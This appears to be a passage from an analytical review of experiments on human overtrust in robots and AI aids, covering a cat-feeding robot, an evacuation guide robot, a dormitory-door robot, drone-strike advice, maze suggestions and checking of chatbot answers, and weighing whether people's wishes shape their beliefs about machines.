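*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies this idea to a flight simulation in which people did several tasks while a machine did another. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention, and the way with the lowest penalty is the same however reliable the machine is. In earlier data, people with constantly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than they should have. But they became more efficient over time, which is hard to reconcile with the machine's reliability having made them complacent.

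A similar standard can be worked out for the cat. Ullrich and colleagues told participants that the cat could survive 2.5 days without food, so they had to make the emergency call after the second missed feeding. A participant who wants to be certain of saving the cat must therefore check at least every second day, which means 14 checks in 28 days, or 3.5 a week. In the paper's abstract, however, the cat dies if the participant goes on safari on the three days when the robot fails, so a check on any of those days would save it. Checking every third day would then be enough, which means nine checks, or about 2.3 a week.

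Participants made an average of 10.7 checks over the four weeks, fewer than the 14 that the stated survival rule requires but more than the nine that are enough according to the abstract. Even in the third week, when they checked least, they averaged 2.3 checks, about as many as the more lenient schedule requires. A participant who followed that schedule would have skipped 19 of 28 checks without putting the cat at risk, so skipping a check does not by itself show overtrust.

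If everyone had checked at the average rate of the third week, on days picked at random, about 30 per cent of participants would have missed all three failures, and about 45 per cent would have missed the first two, which is what matters under the stricter rule. But 58 per cent of the cats died, so participants must have distributed their checks unevenly.

Some people may have checked often and others hardly at all. If half of the participants had never checked and the other half had checked on two days out of three, the average would have been 2.3 checks a week and between 52 and 56 per cent of the cats would have died, which is close to the real result. Participants could also have bunched their checks, for instance by checking early in each week and then not checking for several days. In either case, the average number of checks is a poor guide to how much risk individual participants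 took.

Checking less often than the safe schedule can also be reasonable if a person is willing to accept a small risk. For example, a person might think that the robot fails on one day in ten, with each failure independent of the last. If it takes three missed feedings in a row to kill the cat, her risk of losing it on a four-week trip is about 2 per cent if she never checks. If it takes only two, the risk is about 22 per cent. Many people would accept a 2 per cent risk to see a safari every day, but fewer would accept 22 per cent.

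These figures depend heavily on the assumption that failures are independent. A feeder that has jammed today will probably still be jammed tomorrow, and the robot in the experiment did fail three times in a row. A participant who accurately estimated how often the robot fails might still have underestimated the danger to the cat, because she didn't consider that the robot might stay broken. This mistake would not show up in a trust questionnaire or in the answer to a single question about the chance that the robot will work tomorrow.

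Complacency in the usual sense may not apply here. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments, it occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for people's attention. The participants with the cat had one decision to make each day and nothing to distract them from it, and they chose not to look rather than failing to notice.

### What the experiment kept constant

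The experiment did not test whether dissonance or wishful thinking affected trust, as Ullrich and colleagues suggest in their discussion, because everyone faced the same dull car trip and the same attractive safari on all 28 days. The researchers varied what participants knew about the robot but not how much they stood to gain by trusting it. If people choose convenient beliefs, as in Akerlof and Dickens's model, trust should rise more among those facing a longer or duller trip, but the experiment had no such group.

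The researchers also offer explanations that do not require a wish for the robot to be reliable. One is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that agrees with what one already thinks. They illustrate it with the Wason card task, in which people see four cards marked A, D, 4 and 7, and have to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The most common answer is the A and the 4, although only the A and the 7 could prove the rule wrong. About 4 per cent get it right. The comparison with the cat is imperfect, because a check on the robot could always have revealed a failure. Participants who went on safari avoided testing altogether rather than choosing an uninformative test, and the dull drive gave them a good reason to do so.

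Boredom could explain the fall in checks without any change in trust. The car video was annoying by design, and after several viewings a participant may have been less willing to sit through it. Checking would then have become more tedious over the weeks while the robot's perceived reliability stayed the same. Trust did rise during the same period, but that does not prove it caused the fall in checks.

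The stakes were also lopsided, since participants faced real boredom from the car video but only an imaginary cat could die. A 2012 paper by Gemma Innes-Jones, as summarised in the Aerossurance article, distinguishes people who do not perceive a risk from people who perceive it and decide to tolerate it. A risk to an imaginary cat is easy to tolerate, and Ullrich and colleagues acknowledge that participants might have chosen differently if their own pet had been in danger.

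Participants said they had behaved much as they would in reality, averaging 2.01 on a scale from 1 (just the same) to 7 (completely different). But people are not always good at predicting this, and the participants found the robot only moderately realistic. Pet owners, who may have found it easier to care about the cat, lost it less often than the others (51 against 63 per cent), though the difference was not significant.

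Because the cat's death was fictional, the high number of skipped checks is weaker evidence of overtrust. The fiction may also have weakened any motivated change of belief, since a person who leaves an imaginary cat unfed has little discomfort to relieve. A real pet might make people check more often, but it might also make those who still skip the check more eager to believe in the robot. The experiment therefore doesn't reliably estimate the effect, which could be larger or smaller with a real pet.

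### What the public data could add

Ullrich and colleagues placed their dataset in the University of Munich's public repository in February 2021. The data could help answer the question about unchecked days. A researcher could count each participant's checks in the first three weeks, calculate how much their trust rose over the same period, and compare people who checked often with people who rarely did.

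If participants learned only from the feedings they saw, frequent checkers should have gained more trust. Someone who checked 14 times and saw no failure should put the chance of success at 15/16 (94 per cent), while someone who checked twice should put it at 75 per cent. If rare checkers gained as much trust as frequent ones, observed successes could not fully explain the increase. Motivated belief revision would become more plausible, because rare checkers went on the most safaris and so had the most to justify.

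The comparison would still be hard to interpret, because participants decided for themselves how often to check. Someone optimistic about machines may skip most checks because her trust is growing, rather than the reverse. Others may have cared little about the experiment, chosen the more entertaining videos and filled in the questionnaires carelessly. Comparing people who started with the same level of trust would remove some of these differences, as would testing whether skipped checks in one week predict a rise in trust in the next. But people with the same initial trust can still differ in optimism or in how seriously they take feeding the cat.

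Randomly assigning the videos doesn't solve the problem. For that, the video would have to change how often people checked without affecting their trust in any other way. But it had a strong direct effect on trust and no significant effect on checking.

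## Staged encounters with faulty or doubtful robots

In the cat experiment, participants never met the robot and no real animal could starve. Other researchers have put people in front of a physical robot that had just made a mistake, or whose purpose was unclear, to see whether they would comply with it, and many did. It is harder to establish what they believed about the robot then, or whether they had any reason to want to believe in it.

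### A guide robot in a smoky hallway

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had volunteers follow a guide robot to a meeting room. The robot guided half of them badly. In some trials it circled a room pointlessly, according to Gizmodo Australia, and in others it stopped moving and a researcher told participants it had broken down. While participants read a magazine article and completed a survey in the meeting room, the researchers staged a fire by filling the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm.

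The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that when participants opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, which now had a lit emergency sign and was pointing to an exit at the back of the building. All 26 participants followed the robot, even though the doorway they had come in through was nearby and marked with exit signs. Engadget's *Humans trust this emergency robot more than common sense* (2016) adds that 30 people started the experiment, but two never left the room and the researchers removed two others.

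The result is weak evidence about the effect of the robot's earlier mistakes. Only about 13 of the 26 participants had seen it guide badly. If one in five such people would refuse to follow it, there would still be a 5 per cent chance that none of the 13 refused. Everyone followed the robot, whether or not they had seen a mistake, so their behaviour could not show whether the mistakes had lowered their opinion of it.

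The researchers also ran exploratory trials with worse failures. Robinette told R&D World that of 42 participants in all, 37 followed the robot's instructions, two waited with it and three left by the marked exit. Excluding the 26 people in the main experiment, 11 of 16 followed. In some of these trials the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and even then most people did not leave the way they had come in. Still, the researchers write that errors during the emergency were the only thing they found that could persuade people not to follow, so a mistake seems to matter more if people see it while they are deciding.

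Believing in the robot did not obviously save participants any trouble, since the marked door was close and refusing to follow did not mean a long detour. Fear may have made them wish for a reliable guide, which could have led to wishful thinking, but the researchers did not test this by making some participants more frightened than others and comparing their beliefs.

### Odd requests from a home robot

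In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015) had a home companion robot behave either correctly or faultily, then make unusual requests of participants. Washburn, Shrestha and colleagues (2022), reviewing the experiment in *Exploring Human Compliance Toward a Package Delivery Robot*, report that the faulty robot navigated badly and gave wrong verbal responses. They also report that 27 of the 40 participants poured orange juice on a plant when the robot told them to, and that nobody gave the robot's authority as a reason.

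Participants rated the faulty robot as less reliable and less trustworthy than the working one, but were about as likely to do what it asked. The kind of request mattered more, and people were less willing to do things they could not undo. With only 40 participants, the experiment could have missed a sizeable effect of the faults. If the two groups were equal in size, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in the share who poured the juice would extend about 29 percentage points either way.

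These results are nearly the opposite of what would be expected from motivated belief revision. If people adjusted their beliefs to fit their conduct, those who obeyed a faulty robot should have come to think better of it, narrowing the gap between the two groups' ratings. A clear gap remained. It might have been even wider before the requests, but only ratings from before and after could show that. The simplest reading, though, is that people recognised the robot's faults and poured the juice anyway, perhaps because they assumed the researchers had approved the request or because they did not care about the plant.

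### A robot at the dormitory door

In *Piggybacking Robots*, Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) approached people who, unlike Robinette's and Salem's participants, had not signed up for an experiment. They put a small wheeled robot at the locked entrances of two Harvard dormitories, where a hidden operator made it ask passers-by, "Hello! Would you let me in?" Signs at the doors warned residents not to let strangers follow them in, and less than a week earlier, students had received an email about thieves who got in this way.

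In some trials, the robot stood inside and asked people to let it out. In others, it carried a box of cookies, displayed the logo of an invented delivery company, Robot Grub, and said it was making a delivery. The 108 participants arrived alone or in groups, for a total of 72 trials.

| Robot's request | Individuals who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| To leave, without disguise | 4 of 10 | 1 of 1 |
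| To enter, without disguise | 3 of 16 | 10 of 14 |
| To enter, as a cookie delivery robot | 16 of 21 | 8 of 10 |

The disguise raised the proportion of individuals who let the robot in from 19 to 76 per cent. Booth and colleagues also conclude that individuals were as likely to let the robot in as out, because the difference between the two rates (19 per cent in, 40 per cent out) was not statistically significant. But with 26 people, the experiment was too small to show that the rates are equal.

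In interviews afterwards, participants in 15 of the 72 trials mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, and in 13 of those 15 they had helped it. Among individuals, seven of the eight who mentioned a bomb helped the robot, compared with 16 of the 39 who did not. Across individuals and groups, the effect of mentioning a bomb narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. Booth and colleagues define overtrust as a belief that the robot will not deceive people or put them at risk, but they also count every successful entry as overtrust. A person who opens the door while thinking that the robot may be a bomb is complying without that belief, and a count of opened doors cannot distinguish this from trust.

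Some of these people may have thought of a bomb only when the interviewer asked. According to the paper, the researchers also asked helpers about their concerns or hesitations but asked refusers why they had refused, which could have made helpers more likely to mention a danger. So although the finding suggests that some people helped despite a doubt, it does not show that fear makes people more helpful.

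Their reasons had little to do with the robot's reliability. One woman said she had let it in only to share the video on Snapchat. When the robot had no disguise, many of the people it approached called the situation weird or said they did not know what the robot was for, and some saw no harm in leaving it alone. Booth and colleagues suggest that people may have found it rude to refuse, enjoyed the novelty, or assumed that the dormitory's staff and guards would deal with any danger. According to *In automation we trust* (Zewe, 2016), only one of the 108 participants asked the robot whether it had card access. The robot just repeated its request, and that participant's group let it in.

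After the encounter, the researchers asked participants to rate their trust in autonomous systems in general. People who reported more trust were more likely to have helped, with a correlation of 0.38, which accounts for about 15 per cent of the variation. People who trust autonomous systems may be more willing to help robots, or people who had just helped one may have raised their rating to match. The correlation cannot distinguish between these explanations because trust was measured only after the encounter.

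Participants could refuse by walking past. Holding the door took at least as much effort, so it is unclear what they would have gained by persuading themselves that the robot was harmless. The cookie disguise made the robot more appealing, but it also gave people information about the robot's purpose, so it changed the evidence as well as any motive to believe the robot was harmless.

### Dissonance in the library

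Washburn and colleagues suggest that cognitive dissonance explains such results. They argue that earlier researchers had not explained why people comply with strange requests and overlook a robot's faults. Their main example is a 1966 experiment by Freedman and Fraser, who asked housewives to let five or six men into their homes for two hours to classify household products. Women who had answered a short telephone survey three days earlier were twice as likely to agree. Washburn's team suggests that volunteering for a robot study is like answering the survey, in that agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to whatever the robot asks next.

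The source cited for dissonance is a 1967 paper by Bem on his rival theory, self-perception. That theory fits the telephone survey at least as well as dissonance does, since a woman who has answered a few questions may conclude that she is a helpful person. On either theory, her attitude to helping changes, but she need not think that the men are honest. Similarly, a volunteer who has agreed to help with research need not think that the robot works.

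This explanation, unlike the one Ullrich and colleagues suggested for the cat experiment, does not involve avoiding something unpleasant. It also fits the dormitory study poorly. Booth's passers-by had not agreed to anything before the robot spoke to them, yet three quarters of the individuals who met the cookie robot let it in.

Washburn and colleagues then ran their own study in a university library in Nevada. They asked students to test a delivery robot's navigation by following it to three stops and delivering packages, while an experimenter secretly steered it. The first stop was a help desk, and the second was outside a common room that looked as if it might be private. Among students taking part alone, only two of the 11 with unlabelled packages entered the room to deliver one, and the others left it on the floor outside. Five of the seven with labelled packages went in. The two pairs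 or groups of friends with unlabelled packages also went in.

On one of the two routes, the robot finally stopped at an emergency exit, beeped, and waited for up to a minute. Nobody opened the door in any of the 14 trials. The researchers conclude that the students did not overtrust the robot, but the students do not seem to have realised that it was asking them to do anything, so their inaction was probably not a refusal. One put the package on the ground and remarked that an Amazon driver wouldn't open someone's door. Others waited for a signal. In a separate test at the door of a computer lab, people understood the request only when the robot asked them aloud to open the door.

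When the robot nudged the emergency door, all three people who saw it thought it was malfunctioning, and one ran back to the start to say so. This agrees with the evacuation trials in which errors during the emergency discouraged people from following the robot, but three people is a very small sample. The whole study had 26 valid trials. The researchers discarded ten more because the participants had delivered no packages, and those participants may have been among the least compliant. The researchers also had no comparison group of people who had not agreed to take part, and did not compare students' beliefs about the robot before and after they agreed, so the study did not test their dissonance explanation.

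### Authority, politeness, haste and unnoticed doors

According to the Christian Science Monitor, Robinette's group considered several other explanations for why people followed the robot during the evacuation. Participants may have known that they were in no real danger, wanted to be polite, or thought that they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment. The students among them may also have trusted technology more than other people do. The Georgia Tech Research Institute adds that the robot may have become an "authority figure" that people were more likely to trust under time pressure. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, participants did not trust a robot that had made mistakes.

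A participant may defer to the researchers' authority rather than the robot's. In a laboratory, she may reason that the scientists would not let her come to harm, and do what the robot says because it is theirs. Salem's participants could have complied for this reason and still honestly denied that the robot had any authority over them. But this cannot explain the results of the dormitory study, where participants had no contact with a researcher until after they had decided.

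Politeness could have played a part in all of these encounters. Groups helped the dormitory robot more often than individuals did, but they seem to have done so more for fun than out of politeness, since they mostly laughed and talked about how strange or cool the robot was. Time pressure applies mainly to the evacuation, where a person in a smoky hallway has little time to weigh a robot's record and may follow the first clear instruction. Several participants told Robinette's group that the robot's illuminated sign, which read "EMERGENCY GUIDE ROBOT", had made it seem more legitimate.

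Some people may not have noticed that they had an alternative to following the robot. Washburn and colleagues report that only a third of Robinette's participants noticed the doorway they had entered through. The rest were not choosing between two exits, so we can infer little from their behavior about how they would have compared the two. Psychologists call this kind of oversight selective attention. In a demonstration by Simons and Chabris, half of the people counting basketball passes in a video failed to see someone in a gorilla suit walk through the game.

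Washburn and colleagues tested selective attention on a second route through the library, where the robot stopped near an emergency exit just outside the participants' field of view. About half of the participants noticed the door when the robot only beeped, and nobody noticed it when the robot spoke. There were seven valid trials in one condition and five in the other, so the difference could be due to chance. If the difference is real, an engaging robot can increase people's reliance on it by holding their attention, without making them think it is more reliable.

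### Other routes to overtrust

Newer experiments have found that people also follow robots when unsure of themselves, when they hear a plausible argument or when they feel that the robot is paying attention to them. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, simulated drone strikes and reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. In the first of two experiments, 135 people saw eight images in quick succession, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

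A humanoid robot, either physically present or projected onto a screen, then agreed or disagreed at random. Participants answered and stated their confidence again, then decided whether to fire a missile. They did this 12 times without learning whether they had been right. When the robot disagreed, they changed their answer in 58 per cent of cases, and their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent. Whether the robot was in the room or on the screen made no difference to their decisions.

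Participants overtrusted the robot, because its advice was worthless, but they had no way of knowing it was. A robot that was as accurate as the average participant and made its mistakes independently would disagree with her in about 40 per cent of rounds, or five in 12. The real robot disagreed in half, or about six. Nobody could tell the two apart from so few rounds. A participant who assumed that the robot was slightly better than her at the task would have been sensible to follow it.

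People who switched to the robot's answer were no more confident in it than they had been in their first answer, averaging 48.4 for the new answer and 48.9 for the first. People who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had started out more confident, at 66, and lost about 9 points. Those who switched seem to have followed the robot because they doubted their own memory, even though they weren't sure it was right.

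Holbrook and colleagues also found that participants who rated the robot as more intelligent gave in to it more often. They take this as a sign that people followed it at least partly because they thought it competent, not just out of deference. But participants gave these ratings after all 12 rounds, so it is impossible to tell whether they thought the robot intelligent before they gave in to it. A person who had given in six times might have called it intelligent afterwards to make sense of her own behaviour, which would be a motivated change of belief.

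In a study by Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025), *Who Should I Believe?*, 176 people watched online videos in which a healthcare robot told a fictional user to take medication at 4 pm, but the user remembered the time as 5 pm. When asked what they would do in the user's place, 113 participants chose the robot's time and 53 chose the remembered time. They were then asked for the most likely reason for the discrepancy, and 63 blamed the user, 35 blamed the robot and 35 thought someone else had changed the information. Many participants followed the robot even though they suspected a malfunction or interference by someone else.

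Some of the robots explained themselves by referring to system records, while others simply stated the time. The explanation greatly changed what people thought had gone wrong, but had at most a modest effect on what they said they would do. Half of those who saw the less transparent robot blamed the user, compared with 22 per cent of those who saw the more transparent one. Among people who chose one of the two times, 73 per cent followed the less transparent robot and 63 per cent the more transparent one, which was not a significant difference. The medication was imaginary, and participants may have thought that an hour either way would do no harm.

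Manor, Cohen and colleagues come closer to measuring perceived reliability in *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025). Eighty students took turns with a robotic dog to search an outdoor area for cubes that would help them decipher a code. The dog either found useful cubes or made frequent errors. It also either followed the student and did a "happy dance" when they found a useful cube, or kept its distance and ignored them. Afterwards the students rated their cognitive trust, the belief that a robot is reliable and can do its task accurately.

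Students who worked with an attentive robot dog that made errors trusted it about as much as others trusted a competent one. They trusted the dog much less when it was inattentive and made errors. Attentiveness therefore affected how capable students thought the dog was, even when it performed equally poorly. Students may have grown fond of the attentive dog and wanted it to be good at its job, but Manor and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't depend on what students wanted. People do not expect a machine to respond to their feelings, so when one does, they take it, perhaps mistakenly, as a sign of greater ability in general.

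### What disagreement costs

The traveller in the cat story gave up a safari whenever she checked on her robot. *Persuasion, pride and prejudice* (González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi, 2026) describes another situation in which not trusting a robot was tiresome. Twenty-two secondary school students worked on a geometry problem with a robot that presented itself as a peer. After all of them had produced evidence for the correct solution, the robot proposed a wrong one and defended it. Three students agreed at once, 11 gave in after a debate, and eight held out.

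A student could end the argument by agreeing, so resisting meant continuing to argue. The researchers also asked about trust in the robot's mathematical ability before, during and after the session. Among students who eventually gave in, trust in the robot's information and uncertainty about their own answer seemed to rise together during the debate. This pattern would fit students talking themselves into believing the robot because they wanted to stop arguing, but it would also fit students simply finding its arguments plausible. González-Oliveras and colleagues include dissonance in their theoretical framework, but describe the study as exploratory and do not claim to have tested causes. To separate the two explanations, they would have needed to give all students the same arguments and make it easier for some of them to end the debate without agreeing.

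The other studies provide even less information about cost. A test of motivated belief revision has to vary a motive, hold the evidence constant and measure the belief, and none of these studies does all three.

| Study | What refusing or disagreeing would have cost | What the researchers asked about belief |
|---|---|---|
| Robinette and colleagues | Finding one's own way out through smoke | Why people had followed, after the evacuation |
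| Salem and colleagues | Some awkwardness | How reliable and trustworthy the robot was |
| Booth and colleagues | Walking past a talking robot | Trust in autonomous systems in general, after the encounter |
| Washburn and colleagues | Leaving a delivery unfinished | Impressions of the robot, after the walk |
| Holbrook and colleagues | Openly disagreeing with the robot | Confidence in each answer, before and after the advice |
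| Wang and colleagues | Waiting an hour, in imagination | Trust and the cause of the discrepancy, after the video |
| Manor and colleagues | No request to refuse | Trust in the dog's ability, after the search |
| González-Oliveras and colleagues | A longer debate | Trust in the robot's mathematics, before, during and after |

Another result of the drone experiment hints at a motive. Participants who had first identified a target as an enemy were more likely to change their answer than those who had identified it as an ally. Holbrook and colleagues interpret this as reluctance to simulate killing. If so, people accepted the robot's word more readily when it gave them a reason not to fire, as would be expected if their wishes influenced their beliefs. But someone who thinks that killing a civilian is worse than sparing an enemy has good reason to hold fire when in doubt, and may then have called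 the target an ally to be consistent. To show whether participants believed the target was an ally, the experiment would have had to ask them how probable it was that the target was an enemy, and reward them for accuracy.

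## Experiments that change the cost of checking or doing the work oneself

The researchers who staged encounters with robots did not vary how hard it was for participants to manage without the robot. Other researchers have done so by making a task harder, a machine's answer harder to check, or a mistake more expensive. People often relied on the machine more when managing without it was harder. Someone who judged the machine accurately might do the same, so these experiments can reveal motivated belief revision only if the researchers also asked participants what they thought of the machine.

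### Mazes of three sizes

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, asked online workers which of four exits a maze led to. The mazes measured 10 × 10, 25 × 25 or 50 × 50 squares. A simulated AI on the screen, not a robot, suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. Workers in pilot studies got 83.5 per cent right on their own, so neither was clearly better. The researchers defined overreliance as the percentage of the AI's wrong suggestions that people accepted. Someone guessing at random would accept 25 per cent.

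In the first study, half of the 340 participants saw only the AI's suggestion. The other half also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze, which ran through a wall whenever the AI was wrong. Without highlighting, people accepted more wrong answers in medium mazes than in easy ones. Highlighting reduced overreliance in hard mazes, where following a coloured line saves the most work, but made no clear difference in easy and medium mazes.

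The second study made the check more tedious by replacing the highlighted path with written directions such as "left, up, right". People accepted more wrong answers with written directions than with highlighting, and written directions were no better than no explanation. The researchers also made the check easier by colouring the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw this version accepted none of the wrong answers.

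The researchers paid 114 people a bonus for each hard maze they solved, 1 cent in one half of the experiment and 50 cents in the other. People overrelied less when the bonus was larger. The published estimate appears to be in log-odds. If so, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were about 2.5 times as high with the 1-cent bonus as with the 50-cent bonus. For example, people who accepted 50 per cent of wrong answers with the smaller bonus would accept about 28 per cent with the larger one.

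People would behave this way if they checked only when the expected loss outweighed the effort. In this experiment, the AI was wrong about one maze in four, so a check that always found the right exit would earn an average of 0.25 cents with the 1-cent bonus and 12.5 cents with the 50-cent bonus. A worker who would pay 5 cents to avoid tracing a path through a 50 × 50 maze should therefore accept the suggestion for the small bonus and check it for the large one, even if her opinion of the AI stays the same. In the first three studies, participants received a flat 4 dollars, so checking earned them nothing.

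A last study measured how much participants would pay for convenience. They chose repeatedly between earning 100 credits for solving a maze with only a suggestion and earning fewer credits for solving one with an explanation, and the offer changed until they had no clear preference. They gave up about 19 more credits (just under 2 cents) for highlighting than for written directions. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is at least partly a strategic choice.

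Some participants may have overrelied on the suggestion because they tried to check it and failed, rather than because they didn't try. The researchers left out any medium or hard maze that all six of their test workers had solved, so a participant might have tried to trace the path, got lost and accepted the suggestion. Failed checks are less likely to explain the effect of the bonus, because a 50-cent bonus does not improve anyone's skill at mazes, although it may make them more patient.

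The experiments do not show whether people thought more highly of the AI when checking was harder. The researchers wanted to keep trust constant, so they gave the AI no name, did not state its accuracy, and, after training, stopped telling participants whether their answers were right. At the end, they asked six questions about trust and had participants estimate the AI's accuracy on a slider, but the paper does not report the responses.

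The researchers assigned highlighting at random, and people without it had more to gain from believing that the AI was accurate. If they gave higher estimates of its accuracy than people with highlighting did, wishful thinking might be the reason. But they would also have noticed fewer of its mistakes, which is a good reason to rate it higher. Asking for the estimate right after training, when both groups had seen the AI make the same number of mistakes, would largely avoid this problem.

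### Stacking blocks with a robot arm

*Impact of Cognitive Load on Human Trust in Hybrid Human-Robot Collaboration* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measured trust in a physical robot. Each of 54 participants built three ten-block pyramids with a robot arm, which placed some blocks autonomously and others while the participant controlled it from a keyboard. Participants watched the blocks directly for one pyramid, only through two cameras for another, and through cameras with inverted images for the hardest. They could take over from the robot before any of its steps, but they then lost the reward for that block. If the pyramid collapsed, they lost the reward for all ten.

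After each pyramid, participants answered five questions about their trust in the robot. They also played a version of the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide something with another. The researchers used the result to measure how much responsibility people would hand over to the robot. Trust was higher on both measures after the hardest pyramid than after the easiest. For example, the robot's average rating for doing its job properly was 6.1 out of 7 after the hardest pyramid and 4.8 after the easiest.

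Guo and colleagues suggest that the robot's help mattered more when the work was hard. With inverted images, participants took about seven times as long as the robot to place a block, so the robot saved them a lot of time and effort, which may have raised their expectations of it. This is close to the idea that people think well of a machine because it is convenient, but the researchers proposed their explanation after seeing the results and did not test it.

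The robot may simply have seemed more successful in the hardest sessions. The pyramid survived in 51 of the 54 hardest sessions but only 45 of the 54 easiest, and participants also earned more in the hardest sessions. They could therefore have come to trust the robot more through ordinary learning from better results. They had also just struggled with the keyboard, so a robot that did the same job quickly may have impressed them more.

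In the hardest version, participants whose sense of strain increased more gained less trust in the robot. This result also fits poorly with the idea that relief creates trust, since one might then expect the most strained to gain the most trust. But the robot may have worked badly in some sessions, both straining people and lowering their trust.

The reported numbers are a reason for caution. The difference in questionnaire scores only just reached the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.049). The paper's averages for the individual trust questions are all multiples of one eleventh (6.0909, for example, is 67/11). Eleven participants could produce such averages if they answered in whole numbers, but 54 could not. The paper also does not report how often participants took over from the robot, so it is unclear whether those who trusted it more took over less often.

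### Less confidence in oneself

A person may hand a difficult task to a machine because she has lost confidence in herself, even if her opinion of the machine stays the same. Suppose she has to spot hostile ships on a screen and thinks an automated aid is right 80 per cent of the time. When the screen is quiet, she expects to be right 90 per cent of the time, so she does the work herself. When it is crowded, she expects to be right only 60 per cent of the time, so she uses the aid, although her estimate of its accuracy hasn't changed.

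Patton's (2023) dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, reports three experiments in which people worked on simulated tasks and could decide whether to use automation. In the first experiment, they managed a warehouse under a lower or higher workload. Those who trusted the automation more and themselves less used it more often. The heavier workload did not increase use, possibly because it did not reduce people's confidence in themselves.

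In the second experiment, participants tried to detect hostile ships at four levels of difficulty. Their use of the automation differed between the easiest and hardest levels, so difficulty may affect use once the difference is large enough for people to notice. Patton measured trust and self-confidence only at the end of this experiment, so we cannot tell how either changed as the task became harder. In the third experiment, which used the same task, use depended on how demanding people found the work and on changes in the difference between their trust and their self-confidence.

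The difference between people's trust in the machine and their trust in themselves predicts behaviour well, but it can grow because they trust the machine more or because they trust themselves less. Only the first could be the kind of belief change that might lead to overtrust. Patton also reviewed earlier research and concluded that trust in automation and use of it are too weakly related to use one as a measure of the other.

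### Searching after a robot has searched

Social loafing is the tendency to put less effort into a task when working with others than when working alone. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) tested whether it also happens with a robot. People searched circuit boards for defects, either alone or after a robot had inspected the boards and marked what it found. The robot missed a few defects, and people who worked after it found fewer of these than people who worked alone, although both groups rated their own effort as high. Those who worked after the robot may have looked at the boards for just as long but with less attention.

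An inspector can put in less effort after a robot has checked the boards even if she knows exactly how good the robot is. Suppose that one board in ten has a defect, that a missed defect costs 20 euros, and that a careful search always finds it. When she works alone, a careful search is worth 2 euros per board. If a robot has already found 90 per cent of the defects, only one board in 100 still has an undetected defect, and the same search is worth 20 cents. If she would pay up to 50 cents per board to avoid concentrating, she will concentrate when she works alone but not after the robot.

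An inspector might also feel less responsible for a mistake that the robot made first. To find out whether inspectors who loaf overestimate the robot's accuracy, researchers would have to ask them how many defects they thought it had missed.

### Misjudging how much work a machine saves

People can also misjudge how much effort a machine saves them. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, with 2,691 participants, of how people use an AI chatbot for simple jobs such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medallist. One group predicted how long such jobs would take with and without the chatbot, and expected it to save 55.7 seconds per job. When other people did the jobs, it saved only 7.5 seconds. On the easier jobs, people who used the chatbot took about 10 seconds longer than people who worked alone, partly because they had to type or paste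 in a request.

Someone who thinks a chatbot saves a minute will use it more often than someone who knows it saves a few seconds, even if both think it is equally reliable. A wish might therefore increase reliance by changing how much time or effort people believe they would need without a machine. For example, a cat owner could tell herself that a short drive to check on her feeding robot would take all afternoon. This would be a motivated change in her belief about the drive, not about how well the robot works.

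In the third study, Yu and colleagues randomly assigned people to do two jobs with the chatbot or without it. When they could then choose, those who had started with the chatbot used it for 44.5 per cent of the next jobs, and the others for 27.7 per cent. This first group was also less inclined to think that the next jobs would be quicker to do alone. Because they had been told to use the chatbot, they had no choice of their own to justify, which makes classical dissonance an unlikely explanation. The two groups had also learned different things, since people who had worked alone had just found out how little time the jobs took.

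Yu and colleagues considered dissonance when designing their first study. They took their predictions of how often people would use the chatbot from a separate sample, because people who had stated a preference might have felt they should stick to it. The predicted rate was 33 per cent and the actual rate was 47 per cent. Because the design avoids a possible effect of dissonance, it cannot show whether there was one.

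### How people check AI answers

People may not check an AI's answer even when checking is easy. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity. A text-based chatbot answered each one, and half of its answers were wrong. Participants could look up anything, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Some people always checked and others never did. Whether they checked depended mainly on their existing attitudes toward chatbots, including how much they trusted them, and less on the particular answer.

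This suggests that the effort of checking is only part of the explanation, since everyone had the same websites available. But the researchers measured participants' earlier trust and did not change it, so it is unclear whether people who trust chatbots see no need to check, or people who dislike checking have come to trust chatbots because it suits them. The payment gave participants little reason to check, since Yazan and colleagues describe it as 10 pence per question answered.

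O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analysed 527 written accounts in which researchers described one programming task they had done with an AI assistant and how they had judged the AI's work. In 52.8 per cent of the accounts, they had run the code. Only 3 per cent mentioned automated tests, and 2 per cent mentioned a review by someone else. Running code takes little effort, but a program can run without an error message and still calculate the wrong number.

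The researchers' confidence in their own evaluation was not reliably related to the kind of check they reported, and was more closely related to their confidence in the tool and in themselves. People might feel sure that a quick check is enough because they would rather not do a longer one, or they might know their work well enough to tell when a glance will do, as with a simple chart. O'Brien and colleagues relied on what people chose to write down, so some may have left out checks they had made.

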